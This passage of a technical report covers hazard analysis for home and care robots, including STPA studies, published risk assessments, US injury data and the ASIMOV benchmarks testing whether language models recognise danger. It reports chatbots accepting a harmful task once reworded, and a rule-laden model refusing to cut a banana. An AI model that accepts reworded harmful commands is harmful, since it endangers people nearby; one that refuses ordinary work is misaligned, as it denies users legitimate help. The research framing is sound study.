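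The wording of a task also affected the ratings. All four chatbots rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. A planner might refuse to "put a scald hazard next to a toddler" but accept "put the tea on the table" when the toddler is beside the table. An analyst therefore cannot rely on the planner to recognise a hazard that the instruction does not name.

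The study is limited evidence about home robots. The chatbots rated written tasks and did not control a robot, most of the harmful tasks involved malice rather than everyday carelessness, and one run per prompt gives no reliable failure rate. The models are also nearly three years old. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) reports that the study was published in a journal and describes robots with popular models as "currently unsafe", but the 2023 tests cannot show how often a planner sold in 2026 would make these mistakes. They are still a good reason for an analyst to include such commands in the table.

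### Applications to assistive robots

Two studies of assistive robots have used STPA to examine people's mistakes rather than a planner's commands. The people at the top of a control structure can also act on wrong information, and in a home they are rarely trained operators.

Benali and Caleb-Solly (2024), in *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World*, made videos of situations in which a care robot cannot determine what to do. In one, a person asks for their medicine and the robot finds several boxes in the same place. The researchers divided this handover into parts, gave each an identifier and looked for user actions that could create a hazard. They made a separate list of errors that could occur in any task. They were particularly concerned about older people with memory loss or limited mobility, who might move, gesture or speak in ways the robot does not predict.

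In the video, the robot pauses, asks for help and then delivers the right box. This works if the person knows which medicine to take, but someone with memory loss may confidently choose the wrong one. Benali and Caleb-Solly therefore argue that the robot needs information about the items and about the person's cognition and eyesight. They describe their STPA as an initial abstraction, and it does not measure how often people make these errors.

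Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) did a more detailed analysis in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*. Their prototype, MammoBot, has two arms that support patients with limited upper-body strength during a breast X-ray, when staff cannot hold them because of the radiation. The team described the procedure in eight main steps with help from radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and a spinal injury charity. They applied SHARD guide words to technical and procedural deviations, and used STPA only for actions by the radiographer and the patient.

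In the STPA, the team identified 35 unsafe control actions, 19 of which it rated as high hazards, and seven common user errors, such as acting at the wrong time or trusting the automation too much. Radiographers might approve a movement without checking its safety margins or take an X-ray before the patient is steady. Patients might move unexpectedly, misunderstand an instruction or fail to report discomfort.

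Based on the two analyses, the team refined all 19 of its original requirements and added eight more. It traced 13 of the resulting 27 to SHARD alone, seven to STPA alone and seven to both. These counts do not show which method is better, because the team used the methods for different purposes. The requirements from STPA mostly concern what people understand. For example, the robot must indicate when an automated decision is still provisional, and patients must confirm that they have understood critical instructions.

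Another requirement, which both methods produced, keeps the X-ray locked until the patient's posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms, so no single person can trigger it by pressing a button too soon. The tea robot also depends on a person's answer when it asks where to put a cup. If a trained radiographer may approve a plan without checking it, a tired parent may well say "yes" without listening, so the robot should ask only when it has no safer location to choose.

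Stefanakos and colleagues based their analysis on a modelled procedure and expert judgement, and they present the requirements as a starting point for testing rather than proof of safety. They could model the procedure because every patient goes through much the same steps. A family's instructions don't follow a set procedure, so an analyst would have to work through one robot skill at a time, as with HAZOP.

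### What STPA costs

Leveson, who developed the theory behind STPA, and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the accident causes that older methods found, and many more, in much less time and at much lower cost. The two comparisons described in the section on FMEA do not support so strong a claim, since STPA missed some hazards in one and took the longest in the other.

The results also depend on the analyst, because STPA requires a context for each unsafe command but does not supply one. An analyst who had never lived with a small child might list only a wobbly table in the place(cup, low table) row and miss that a child could reach the cup. The four ways a command can be unsafe help the analyst search for contexts, but they cannot show that the search is complete.

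Contexts also make the table grow quickly. The 60 rows for place double with each yes-or-no circumstance the analyst adds. Adding whether a child is present, whether an adult is nearby and whether the floor is wet would produce 480 rows. At five minutes each, these would take 40 hours for one skill, before the analyst wrote any loss scenarios. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, also call the work time-consuming and use language models to draft parts of it.

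Finally, STPA gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that software and people, unlike worn parts, do not fail at random. They also cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in ten million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

Their scepticism is reasonable, but a manufacturer still has to decide which constraints to deal with first and how reliable each safety function must be. Tracing a constraint to a loss helps only a little, because L-1 covers both a bruise and a fatal scald. To choose a performance level, the engineer has to return to severity, exposure and the chance of avoiding harm, none of which STPA quantifies.

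## What published risk assessments of domestic and care robots contain

An engineer judging how severe and how likely a harm is could learn a lot from another team's finished risk assessment, but these are hard to obtain, partly because ISO 12100 lets manufacturers keep theirs private. Most public assessments come from university projects and cover single-task prototypes. They still show which hazards engineers notice in a particular design and how much the results depend on the engineers' assumptions about the room and the people in it.

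### A part-sorting robot with 22 safety rules

In *Building Safer Robots*, Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2012) analysed a simulated PeopleBot, a wheeled research robot. It had to collect a part from a dispenser, inspect it and carry it 3 m to a conveyor for good parts or one for bad parts. In a second version of the task, a person could also hand it the part. This is a factory task, but the researchers intended the method for personal robots, and taking a part from someone's hand is much like taking a cup.

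The analysts broke the robot's job into steps and applied the SHARD guide words to them. They then went through a checklist of things a robot might encounter, which they had compiled by imagining a shop floor, a restaurant and a home. They used the dimensions of Care-O-bot 3, a narrow robot that can stow its arm, to picture what would fit where. The checklist includes rugs on which wheels slip, open fires, tablecloths, deaf people who may not hear a spoken instruction, and children who grab and climb.

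The team rated the frequency and severity of each hazard using a matrix from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. The matrix sorts risks into four classes, from intolerable to negligible, and every risk in the top two classes needed a safety requirement. The ratings were based on judgement and experience. Woodman and colleagues acknowledge that probabilities quickly become harder to estimate as the robot's surroundings become more complex.

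The analysis led to 22 rules that software could enforce by restricting the robot's motors. Three abort the job (for instance, when the robot detects a fire), 14 stop some or all of the motors, and five slow the robot down. Seven came from the checklist. One of these stops the robot when its weight changes unexpectedly, as might happen if the three-year-old in the example household hung from its arm. Another keeps it from driving on a wet floor.

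So an analysis using only the guide words would have missed nearly a third of the rules. However, the same people wrote the checklist and did the analysis, so another team might have thought of some of these hazards without the checklist.

One requirement is that the robot must slow down when it is carrying an object and a person is present. Woodman and colleagues scored the risk at 0.75, multiplying 0.5 for direct harm to one person by 1.5 for medium severity. They were concerned about the robot moving too fast near someone, so the rule applies to any object, and a pan of hot fat would get the same score as a metal bracket. That is reasonable when every object is a part to be sorted, but a home robot would need a separate score for each class of object.

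### A robot that dresses people

*Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (2021) describes an analysis of Baxter, a two-armed robot that researchers at the University of the West of England used to help people put on jackets, surgical gowns and shoes. The team used SHARD and UML diagrams to analyse the robot's errors, and STPA to analyse the user's. The paper reports 105 hazards from robot errors and 41 from user errors.

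The larger figure, 105, probably overstates how many ways the robot could hurt someone. The researchers applied five guide words to each point in a flow chart and rated every combination, with "no hazard" as one of the possible ratings. The paper reports 20 points, which would make 100 combinations, but 21 points would make exactly 105. The total therefore seems to count every combination, including any rated "no hazard".

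The high and medium risks from users fall into three groups. The person may lose their balance or get tangled in the garment, so that the robot pulls or hits them. The person or someone else may block the robot's arm or its view. The person may also move suddenly, get distracted or misunderstand what the robot needs them to do. Many of these can happen at any stage of dressing. For example, a person can lose their balance with one arm in a sleeve or with both.

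The severity scale runs from annoyance to "high", which covers strains, sprains and incapacity. The researchers compare it to levels 1 to 3 of the six-level Abbreviated Injury Scale used in medicine. A fall or a collar pulled tight around the neck could kill a frail person, but their scale has no separate level for fatal injuries.

The researchers include annoyance in their hazard analysis, which is unusual, because a robot that keeps making people wait may distract them or lose their trust. They also propose a new guide word, "periodically", to find harm that builds up through repetition, such as a person becoming dependent on a robot that helps too often. They recommend involving healthcare experts because an engineer could not judge that alone.

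They also recommend modelling the force the robot exerts through the garment and letting the user check its plan before it acts. They warn against relying on emergency stops, because a robot that freezes halfway through helping someone into a jacket could injure them. Hard braking creates a similar hazard when the tea robot is carrying an open cup.

The analysis considers relatives and pets only as possible causes of harm to the user. It would therefore treat the three-year-old as a distraction for her grandmother but not as someone the robot might injure. The researchers acknowledge this gap and fear that including everyone nearby would make the number of combinations unmanageable. Later work has also focused on the user. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025) lists garment snags, excessive force and discomfort as the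 hazards of the task, all of which affect the person being dressed.

### Assumptions about the setting

Dogramadzi and colleagues state their assumptions about a robot waiter unusually explicitly. They had five settings in mind, including a home. They assumed that the robot would work on a single flat storey without stairs, that somebody else would prepare each drink and put it in a known place, and that spills at the bar would drain away or bar staff would promptly clean them up.

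A manufacturer that reused the worksheet for a house would have to put back the hazards that these assumptions removed, since most homes have no bar staff and many have stairs. Tea spilled on a kitchen floor, for example, could go unnoticed for an hour. The manufacturer can identify these hazards because the assumptions are written down. Without that list, a reader might think the team had dealt with stairs because they are not on the worksheet.

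According to the University of York's *Assistive robots in healthcare*, CHIRON, a British project on robots for personal care, held workshops to learn about the setting from care providers in hospitals and residential homes. The team turned the results into scenarios, then combined these with the environmental survey method to write functional and safety requirements.

The project also looked beyond robot standards. Slides from its conference, CHIRON (2018), include British rules on lifting equipment and the principles of the Care Quality Commission, which regulates care services in England. Those principles require staff to treat people with dignity, compassion and respect. A robot could violate them without injuring anyone, for example by hoisting someone out of bed and leaving them half dressed in front of visitors, and a hazard analysis limited to injury would not cover this.

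### Japan's care-robot programme

Guidance published in Japan is meant to save manufacturers from starting each risk assessment from scratch. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST, 2018) reported that developers of care robots had been working by trial and error because no document covered safe design, testing and the needs of the people receiving care. AIST helped produce a guidebook to fill the gap, and has also published a safety handbook for developers with its partners.

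*Development of Safety Guideline of Robotic devices for Nursing care* (2025), a report from Japan's medical research agency, AMED, reports that inexperienced developers find it hard to choose safety measures from a risk assessment of each product. AMED therefore funded a project from October 2021 to March 2025 to write guidelines for groups of products. AMED's project summary (2024) lists the groups as wearable transfer aids, other transfer aids and outdoor mobility aids. For each group, the team analysed the risks, set the safety requirements, worked out numerical limits and developed tests.

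Sharing an assessment this way makes sense because transfer aids all do much the same job, so someone building a new one can start from known hazards, such as a person slipping out of a sling. By contrast, two general-purpose home robots may have little in common beyond their wheels and arms.

A blank form from Aichi Prefecture, *実証実験対象ロボット リスクアセスメントシート*, shows how a Japanese authority asks developers to score risks before they try out a robot in public. The developer calculates

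*R* = *S* × (*F* + *P* + *A*)

where *S* is severity from 1 to 4, *F* is exposure from 1 to 4, and *P* is the probability of a hazardous event from 1 to 4. *A* is 3 if a person cannot avoid the harm and 1 if they might. A score of 15 or more is unacceptable, 7 to 14 is acceptable under conditions, and 6 or less needs no action.

A developer might score an open cup of hot tea carried past the child as *S* = 4, for an injury that needs long treatment, and 3 for each of the other factors, giving 36. The scores for possible protective measures are also illustrative.

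| Measure | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × (3 + 3 + 3) | 36 | Unacceptable |
| Closed carrier | 4 × (3 + 1 + 3) | 28 | Unacceptable |
| Cooler tea, so that first aid is enough | 2 × (3 + 3 + 3) | 18 | Unacceptable |
| Closed carrier and cooler tea | 2 × (3 + 1 + 3) | 14 | Acceptable under conditions |

With *S* = 4, the score falls below 15 only when all three other factors are at their minimum. The formula therefore favors making accidents less severe, which agrees with the priority that ISO 12100 gives to inherently safe design. But the numbers are rankings, so the objection to multiplying FMEA scores also applies here. The developer could enter *P* = 1 whether the closed carrier prevents 99% of spills or only half of them.

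Records of what goes wrong in use could make such scores less arbitrary. Mitsubishi Research Institute (2021), in *介護ロボットの安全・安心な利用のための手引き*, collected near misses from care facilities that adopted robots early, but warned that there were still few cases. Staff in these facilities can also step in when a robot makes a mistake, so these near misses may not represent what happens in homes where an older person is alone with a robot.

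### What a certificate discloses

An independent body that certifies a robot must examine evidence that the public does not see. Panasonic (2014) announced that its Resyone, a device that helps people get out of bed, was the first product in the world to be certified under ISO 13482. The Japan Quality Assurance Organization (JQA) carried out the appraisal. A buyer can learn from this which product was certified, under which standard and by whom, but not which hazards Panasonic found or how it rated them.

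According to New Atlas, Panasonic's Resyone is a robotic bed, whereas the company's earlier transfer robot lifted patients with two arms under their back and legs. Because the bed moves the person without picking them up, it removes the risk of the arms dropping them. This looks like inherently safe design, although Panasonic may have changed the machine mainly to make it more practical.

Other early certificates covered different kinds of machines. CYBERDYNE (2014) obtained certificates for two versions of its HAL device, which workers and caregivers wear around the lower back. The Japan Automobile Research Institute's *ISO 13482に基づく移動型ロボットの認証* (2015) announced a certificate for the RT.1, a motorised walking aid, as a "mobile servant robot". The tea robot would belong to the same category, even though it handles hot drinks and the RT.1 supports a person who is walking. A buyer can therefore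 learn little from a certificate's category about the tasks the assessors considered.

Some announcements give more detail. Panasonic (2019) describes a certified safety control system for mobile robots that prevents collisions, monitors speed and detects faulty sensors. The certificate shows that the system meets IEC 62061, one of the standards for reliable safety functions that ISO 13482 refers to. This is useful information about how the robot moves, but it would not help a parent find out whether a robot with the same system might hand a child a knife.

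For the parent, a summary of the risk assessment would be more useful. It could state who the manufacturer expected to be in the room, which tasks it analysed and which risks remain. A Japanese product-information template for wearable transfer aids already covers part of this. It has fields for the people who must not use the device, the places and situations in which nobody should use it, and the kinds of use that could cause an accident. A version for general home robots could add a list of objects that the robot must not handle. Manufacturers could publish this information without revealing much about their designs.

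### Humanoids for the home

The need for such information is growing as companies prepare to sell humanoids to households. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that 1X, the maker of the home robot NEO, and other companies have many advance orders, while standards for humanoids that work without fences are far from ready. Erikk Cass of iMerit, which prepares AI training data, describes a busy home as especially difficult because children and pets move unpredictably, the light changes, and clutter hides things from view.

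Koetsier points out that a polished demonstration shows only what a robot can do in ideal conditions. A video of a humanoid loading a dishwasher does not show how often the robot broke a glass in rehearsal or whether someone was controlling it from another room. Cass argues that a trustworthy company should be able to show how its robots keep learning from failures, although his employer could profit from that view.

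Some claims about how dangerous a humanoid can be come from a lawsuit that Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, filed against the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that the company fired him days after he raised concerns with executives. He also alleges that it dismissed several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to get a humanoid to market quickly.

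*Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Gruendel, the engineer, had warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. Mike Kalil's blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* attributes this to tests of Figure 02, so the result may not apply to the newer Figure 03. The news aggregator Particle also reports allegations that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door and that the company weakened a safety plan after showing it to prospective investors.

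These are one side's allegations in a legal dispute, and the blog and the aggregator are weak sources for the details. The case still shows how little an outsider can check without test data. Even an accurate maximum force, if measured during a fast movement, would be a poor guide to the risk from a robot that its software keeps slow. If the moving part of an arm has a mass of 4 kg, it carries 2 joules of kinetic energy at 1 m/s and 18 joules at 3 m/s. The injury also depends on which part of the body the arm hits and how hard the arm's surface is. Because ISO 13482 lacks agreed injury limits, the maker would have to explain why it considers its own limit safe for a small child.

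Mass and force figures would also leave out much of what a general-purpose robot can do, since even a lightweight, low-force humanoid can carry boiling water. To judge that risk, a family would need to know which objects the robot will not handle, how it recognises them, and whether the same restrictions apply when a remote operator takes control.

### What recurs and what is missing

The three university analyses with the most detail used similar methods, although they covered very different jobs.

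| Robot | Job assumed | People considered | Method and result | Prominent hazards | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated PeopleBot | Sort parts, with or without a person's help | One user; the checklist adds children and deaf people | SHARD and checklist; 22 rules | Collisions, unexpected movement, wet floors | Slow down or stop |
| Baxter | Help someone put on a jacket, gown or shoes | The user; others only as a source of interference | SHARD with UML, and STPA; 105 robot-error and 41 user-error entries | Loss of balance, tangled garments, poor timing | Model forces, let the user check the plan |
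| Robot waiter | Fetch and deliver one drink at a time | Customers, with children raised in discussion | Partial SHARD analysis, which led to the survey method; no total | Arm striking the table, slipping cups, excessive speed | Proximity sensors, a better gripper |

Collisions, poor timing and handover mistakes recur across the three analyses. The mammography robot described earlier had similar problems with people acting too soon. An engineer starting on a new home robot can reasonably expect these hazards and look for them first. The analyses cannot establish how common each hazard is, though, because their teams overlapped and used many of the same guide words.

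Harm from the objects a robot handles gets much less attention. Woodman and colleagues list hot equipment in their checklist as something for the robot to recognise and avoid, not as something it might carry. The waiter team excluded hot drinks by assumption. The dressing analysis includes tangling and pulling by the garment, but the garment is the only object involved, and the researchers knew in advance what it would be.

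The wider research has a similar emphasis. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most concentrated on physical safety, where recent work deals with avoiding collisions, making robots yield on contact, and coping with faults and falls. Fewer addressed standards, cybersecurity or social and ethical questions, and Sárosi found that research was slow to take up key safety standards. Collision studies can still help a manufacturer meet ISO 13482, but the research gives engineers less help with deciding what a robot arm should be allowed to carry than with stopping the arm.

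None of these assessments covers an open set of tasks, because each team began by breaking a known job into steps. The part-sorting analysis comes closest, since about two-thirds of its 22 rules do not depend on the details of the sorting job. A rule such as stopping on a wet floor would also apply to a robot carrying tea, laundry or scissors. These general rules cover the robot's movement and surroundings, so a manufacturer would still have to add rules about the objects the robot carries.

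## Ranking hazards with home injury data

Most published robot assessments rate severity and likelihood by judgement. Injury surveillance gives engineers counts they can use. Hospitals record why people come to their emergency departments, and a government agency uses a sample of those records to estimate how many people nationwide had each kind of accident. Hardly any of these accidents involve a robot, but many begin with something a home robot could also do, such as putting a hot drink on a low table.

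### From an emergency visit to a national estimate

The main American system is the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has run since the 1970s. For each injury, NEISS records the patient's age and sex, a diagnosis, codes for the products involved and a short narrative. Researchers need the narratives because the codes leave out much of what happened. In CPSC's example of someone who gets hurt while eating on a bicycle, there is a code for bicycles but none for eating, so a researcher has to search the text. An engineer counting children who pulled a hot drink off a table would have to do the same.

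According to CPSC's *NEISS Frequently Asked Questions*, the sample drawn in 1997 has about 100 hospitals, divided into four groups by size and a separate group of children's hospitals. Each case has a weight that reflects how many hospitals the reporting hospital represents. If a group contains 1,000 hospitals and 20 of them report, each case counts as 50. If five stop reporting, the weight rises to about 67. When a hospital drops out, CPSC tries to recruit a replacement, starting with the closest hospital in the same group.

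Adding up the weights gives the national estimate. CPSC publishes a coefficient of variation (CV) with each one, from which users can calculate a 95% confidence interval:

estimate ± 1.96 × estimate × CV

For an estimate of 100,000 with a CV of 0.09, the interval runs from 82,360 to 117,640.

The EU Injury Database collects similar records from hospitals in European countries. Britain's Home Accident Surveillance System ran until 2002, so its records cover homes of more than twenty years ago.

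### NEISS after the cuts of 2025

In 2000, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began paying CPSC to record injuries that did not involve a consumer product. Carrier Management (2025) reports that layoffs and budget cuts at the CDC ended this programme in April 2025, and that a source expected NEISS to collect 20 to 65 per cent less data. Douglas, reporting for Reuters, lists car accidents and adverse drug effects among the injuries no longer recorded. The drug data would have been useful for assessing a robot that fetches medicine, but CPSC continued to record product-related injuries.

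Axios' *Accidental death data threatened by Trump CDC cuts* (2025) reports that layoffs at the CDC left few people to analyse NEISS data or run WISQARS, the agency's online injury statistics, and that the president's 2026 budget request would have ended funding for both.

CPSC is replacing NEISS with NEISS-R, which will take data electronically from health records in all 50 states. CPSC (2026) put the old sample at roughly 70 hospitals, with none in 14 states, and expects NEISS-R to be fully in effect by the beginning of 2027. Foley & Lardner's *CPSC Announces Updated National Electronic Injury Surveillance System* says the number of records should grow from about 400,000 a year to roughly 2 million.

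More records would help engineers find rare accidents, but the change of method will make it hard to compare figures from before and after 2027. Engineers will also need to check whether each record still has a usable narrative. The American Hospital Association (2026) supports the aim of detecting hazards earlier. *Modernization or Misstep?* (Griffin, 2026) raises concerns about privacy and consumer protection, and describes NEISS as a "follow-back" system, meaning that investigators can go back to a case for more detail. CPSC plans to support removing patients' identities before it receives the data, which could make follow-up harder. Robot designers would learn more from an interview about how an accident happened, such as who put a cup where, than from many more coded records.

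### Home injuries by age

All figures below are NEISS estimates of injuries treated in American emergency departments. They come from the National Safety Council's *Consumer Product Injuries*, CPSC's *NEISS Data Highlights (Top 20 Product Groups by Age Group)*, the Children's Safety Network's *Non-Fatal Burn Injuries in U.S. Infants, Children, and Adolescents* (2025) and Sun Times News' *CPSC urges families to protect children during National Window Safety Week*.

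| Injuries involving | Age | Estimated cases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, ramps, landings and floors | All ages | 3,101,789 in 2024 | National Safety Council |
| Burns from consumer products | Under 20 | About 74,000 a year, 2020–2023 | Children's Safety Network |
| Counters and countertops | About 1 to 4 | 15,271 in 2024 | CPSC |
| Falls from windows | 12 and under | 5,600 in 2024 | Sun Times News |

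People over 65 and children under five have the highest rates of injuries involving stairs and floors. In the example household, these are the grandmother and the three-year-old. The burns include scalds and contact burns from objects such as irons and stoves. Window falls are far rarer, but about one in three of the children who fell needed a hospital stay.

The age range for countertops is inferred from CPSC's rate of 103.3 per 100,000, which implies a group of about 14.8 million, roughly the number of American children aged one to four. With a CV of 0.13, the true number of injuries probably lies between 11,400 and 19,200. The National Safety Council warns that the product involved may not have caused the injury, so a child who runs into the edge of a countertop may be counted the same way as one who pulls a pan off it.

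Engineers can filter the NEISS datasets by diagnosis and age to count poisonings and cuts. Counting furniture tip-overs takes more work. A product code identifies the chest of drawers, but engineers have to read the narrative to learn whether the child pulled it over or bumped into it.

Deaths follow a different pattern from emergency visits. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites National Safety Council figures of nearly a quarter of a million preventable deaths in the United States in 2023. Typically, over half of such deaths happen at home, and the leading causes are falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning. A manufacturer that ranked hazards by emergency visits alone could rank choking and drowning much too low.

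### Turning counts into priorities

An engineer can combine the counts with two other factors to decide which hazards to work on first:

priority = *N* × *w* × *q*

*N* is the estimated number of cases per year, *w* is a severity weight, and *q* is the share of cases triggered by an act the robot could perform.

Suppose an injury that needs a hospital stay counts ten times as much as one that does not. If a share *h* of patients stay in hospital, the average weight *w* is 1 + 9*h*. For window falls, *h* is about a third, so *w* is about 4.

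The engineer has to estimate *q* by reading injury narratives. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reproduces some from 2023. In one, a mother gave her ten-year-old daughter a teaspoon of synthetic dye instead of the liquid she meant to give her. A robot could make the same mistake, so the case counts towards *q*. In another, a 56-year-old woman cut her finger while cleaning kitchen tongs. This case does not count, because she would not have been hurt if a robot had cleaned them. In a third, someone stepped on a nail. This case counts only if a robot could have left the nail there, and the narrative does not include that information.

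The table covers scalds, falls on stairs and floors, and falls from windows. The robot could cause a scald by serving tea or putting it within reach, a fall by leaving a toy on the stairs or spilling water, and a window fall by opening a window or moving a chair underneath it.

| Category | *N* | *w* | *q* | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs and floors, all ages | 3,101,789 | 2.8 (assumes 20% stay in hospital) | 1% (assumed) | 86,900 |
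| Scalds, under 20 | 29,600 (assumes 40% of the 74,000 burns) | 1.9 (assumes 10% stay in hospital) | 50% (assumed) | 28,100 |
| Window falls, 12 and under | 5,600 | 4.0 | 30% (assumed) | 6,700 |

Falls rank first because there are so many, even though the robot could have triggered only one in a hundred of them. If that share were below about one in 310, scalds would rank first. At one in 500, for example, the priority of falls would drop to about 17,400. Window falls would stay last even if the robot could have triggered all of them, which would give them a priority of 22,400. Counting a hospital stay as 50 times worse instead of ten times worse doesn't change the order.

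The ranking of falls and scalds depends mostly on *q* for falls. The engineer could spend a few days improving that estimate by reading, say, 1,000 narratives sampled in proportion to their weights. If ten describe something the robot could have done, the 95% interval for *q* runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and falls still rank first. If only three do, the interval is about 0.1% to 0.9%, so either hazard could rank first. The 18% sampling error in the national totals is small compared with this uncertainty.

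The comparison is biased because the fall data cover all ages, while the scald data leave out adults. Including adult scalds would raise the figure in the second row. National totals also fit individual homes badly, since window falls are of little concern in a bungalow. A manufacturer could repeat the calculation for homes with small children and for homes with frail older people. The ranking only sets the order in which to address the hazards. Under ISO 12100, the manufacturer still has to decide whether the risk in the bottom row is acceptable.

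### What emergency records leave out

NEISS covers only injuries seen in emergency departments. CPSC's *Death and Injury Report 2024* describes a model that estimates how many people got medical treatment elsewhere, using ratios that depend on age, sex, diagnosis, body part and whether similar patients stay in hospital. The model does not cover injuries that people treat themselves at home. Near misses leave no hospital record, so engineers need other sources, such as the reports from Japanese care facilities mentioned earlier.

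The records also don't measure exposure. They count the children who were burned but not the hot drinks people carried past children without an accident. Suppose 35 million American households with children each carry four hot drinks a day, or about 51 billion a year in total. Even if drinks caused all 29,600 scalds in the calculation above, that would be only one scald per 1.7 million drinks. A manufacturer might consider a robot safe after 10,000 deliveries without a scald, but that trial would only show with 95% confidence that the robot's rate is below about one in 3,300, a limit roughly 500 times the household rate.

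Injuries peculiar to robots are missing from home injury data because few people have had their hair caught in a robot's wrist or tripped over a robot that stopped silently behind them. *N* for these accidents is close to zero, so the engineer has to identify these hazards from ISO 13482 and the structured analyses instead.

The formula is most misleading for acts that people avoid without thinking. Hardly any adult hands a toddler a bread knife, so few such injuries reach a hospital and the formula gives the act a priority near zero. But *N* is small because people are careful, and a planner without this caution could hand over the knife as readily as a spoon. When a category has a low count, the engineer should check whether the act is harmless or just rare. For a rare act, it would be more useful to estimate how often the robot might do it and how many of those occasions would end in injury.

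### ASIMOV: injury reports as test questions

Google DeepMind has used NEISS narratives to test whether language models recognise danger. For their ASIMOV benchmark, Sermanet and colleagues had the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite 338,265 cases from 2023 as short first-person scenarios, with actions that would make the injury more or less likely. In one, a school custodian has mopped the hallway floors just before classes change, and the model under test has to judge whether leaving without putting up warning signs is undesirable. To make some questions harder, a language model added a fact that should reverse the right answer.

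This produced more than 2.3 million actions for training but only 319 for validation, of which 163 had human labels. On the injury questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo each matched people's judgements about 90% of the time. Giving Gemini six written rules raised its score from 89.7% to 94.7%, a gain of about eight answers if the scores are based on the 163 labelled actions.

Sermanet and colleagues call such a set of rules a constitution and put it at the start of the model's prompt. To generate rules, they took images of people and robots doing everyday tasks and had an image model add something dangerous, such as a chainsaw on a table. Gemini then generated good and bad instructions for the altered scene and wrote rules against the bad ones. Further steps merged overlapping rules and amended them to deal with counterexamples. The generated rules improved the answers to questions based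 on injury reports, although the rules themselves did not come from those reports.

One of the resulting rules, to avoid dropping objects from a height, is sensible, but a tester would need to know which objects and what height. Longer constitutions tended to do better, and the one with the best average across the benchmark was about 300,000 characters long, the length of a short novel. Rules can also make a model too cautious. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues say that the constitutions are for research and not for robots that need safety guarantees.

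Jindal and colleagues used more human checking to build the successor, ASIMOV-2.0. One language model wrote each scenario from a NEISS report, another could criticise it, and five people answered the questions about it. The researchers discarded scenarios on which the raters disagreed too much. In one scenario they kept, which would suit the example household, a three-year-old boy has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell the grandmother at once. The model being tested has to choose the most likely injury, rate its severity, and judge how the action changes the risk.

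The benchmark has 319 text scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images paired with a physical limit, such as the most a robot can lift. Jindal and colleagues tested several models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury (text) | 92.3% on average for the three models |
| Recognise a severe risk (text) | 88.7% on average for the three models |
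| Judge how an action changes the risk (text) | 74% for the best model |
| Judge severity after the action (text) | 66% for the best model |
| Point only to objects within the robot's limits (images) | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models were much worse at judging the effects of actions, which a planner has to do, than at naming injuries. Their score of 74% on the questions about actions is well above the 38% that a model would get by always answering "no change". But the action increases the risk in only 41 of the 319 scenarios, and those matter most for a robot deciding where to put a cup. A model could score 74% overall and still get many of them wrong.

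GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40% lower on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27% lower, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell less. Gemini's estimate of the last moment at which a robot could prevent the injury was off by 0.75 seconds on average. A three-year-old walking at 1 m/s covers 75 cm in that time, enough to bring the cup within her reach. Smaller models, which a robot could run without an internet connection, generally did worse. After Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on 200 more examples, it had fewer violations on the images than any other model they tested.

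ASIMOV cannot replace the ranking. Jindal and colleagues rebalanced the diagnoses so that rare injuries would get enough questions. This is sensible in a test, but it removes the injury frequencies, so a score of 92% does not mean that the model would recognise 92% of real home accidents. The text scenarios also describe the hazard, such as the pill in the child's mouth, whereas a robot would have to notice it.

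The three models are now more than a year old, and later results are harder to interpret. Graesser and Xu (2026) report in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that Google DeepMind's robotics models were better than Gemini 3.0 Flash at perceiving risks in scenarios based on injury reports, by 6% on text and 10% on video. They don't give the underlying scores. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, instead report that the next model, released in July 2026, improved at obeying physical limits and detecting people nearby. The model stopped a humanoid when someone came close and resumed work once the area was clear.

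Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduces another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that is closer to a planner's work. It tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, can tell whether a task is possible and asks a person when it is unsure. *ARC* (2026) argues that passing such a test is necessary but not enough, because it does not certify the whole system or settle what a particular robot may do in a particular place. Google DeepMind, the developer, tells users in *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) not to rely on its robotics models for safety-critical work in which a malfunction could foreseeably lead to death, injury or property damage. This warning would seem to cover carrying hot tea past a three-year-old.

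## Turning home safety advice for people into rules for robots

Injury counts help engineers choose which accidents to prevent first, but they do not specify what the robot should do. Public agencies have written short, plain advice for families about many of these accidents. Engineers can reuse much of it once they work out what each sentence leaves to the reader's common sense.

### Advice with and without numbers

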